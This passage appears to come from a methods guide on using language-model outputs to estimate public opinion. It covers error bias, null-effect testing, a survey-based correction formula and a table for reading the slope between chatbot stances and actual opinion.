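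The other condition is that the model's errors must not distort the quantity being studied. Suppose Democrats and Republicans both give $50 to charity on average, but a model predicts $55 for Democrats and $45 for Republicans. Its overall average is right, but its predictions show a $10 difference between the parties that doesn't exist. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues describe, a model labelled 90 percent of cases correctly, but an estimate based on its labels was off by about 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

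A test also needs cases where there is no effect or consensus to find. In a comparison of 156 published studies, models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects found in people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people. Testing only the effects that were significant in people would have hidden this. Similarly, testing only questions with large majorities would hide a model's tendency to indicate agreement where there is none.

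Since researchers can seldom show that a model meets the second condition, Hullman and colleagues prefer to survey some real people and correct the model's answers. In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected estimate = model's average for everyone − (model's average for the surveyed people − their real average).

A model might predict 72 percent support among all adults and 70 percent among 200 randomly chosen adults. If a survey of those 200 finds 62 percent support, the model's prediction for them was 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all adults is 72 − 8 = 64 percent. This correction removes systematic error on average, although an estimate based on any one small survey can still be wrong. So far, the gain over using the survey alone is modest. In one study, adding 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas helped no more than adding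 1,275 human decisions would have.

A similar correction can turn a chatbot's stances into estimates of opinion, but only if the slope is well above zero. With a slope of 0.5 around the centre, a stance of 0.6 suggests 70 percent support, and any error in the stance doubles in the estimate. With a slope of 0.1, the error grows tenfold. With a slope of zero, the stance is the same whatever people think, so no correction can recover their opinion.

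### What each result means

| Result | What a reader can conclude for this population and these questions |
|---|---|
| Slope near 1, points close to the diagonal | The stances track the share of people in favour, and a stance near 0 or 1 indicates a consensus |
| Slope well above 1, stances near 0 or 1 | The answers give the majority's side, but a narrow majority looks like a consensus |
| Slope between 0 and 1, points close to a line | The answers show which policies are more popular but understate or shift people's agreement |
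| Slope between 0 and 1, points widely scattered | The answers follow opinion loosely, so any single one is a poor guide |
| Slope near 0, nearly all replies balanced | The answers carry no information about how people divide |
| Slope near 0, many one-sided replies | The model takes positions, or picks sides by chance, without following this population |

If the slope is near zero but the estimates from step 6 are accurate, the model has information about public opinion that its default answers leave out. A reader can get that information by asking for percentages. The balanced answers may still be useful, and people on both sides may approve of them.

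The slope can't show why a model balances. If the company has published the chatbot's system prompt, someone with access to the model through a developer interface can repeat the test with and without that prompt. If the model balances only with the prompt, the prompt is the cause. If it balances either way, the balancing probably comes from training.
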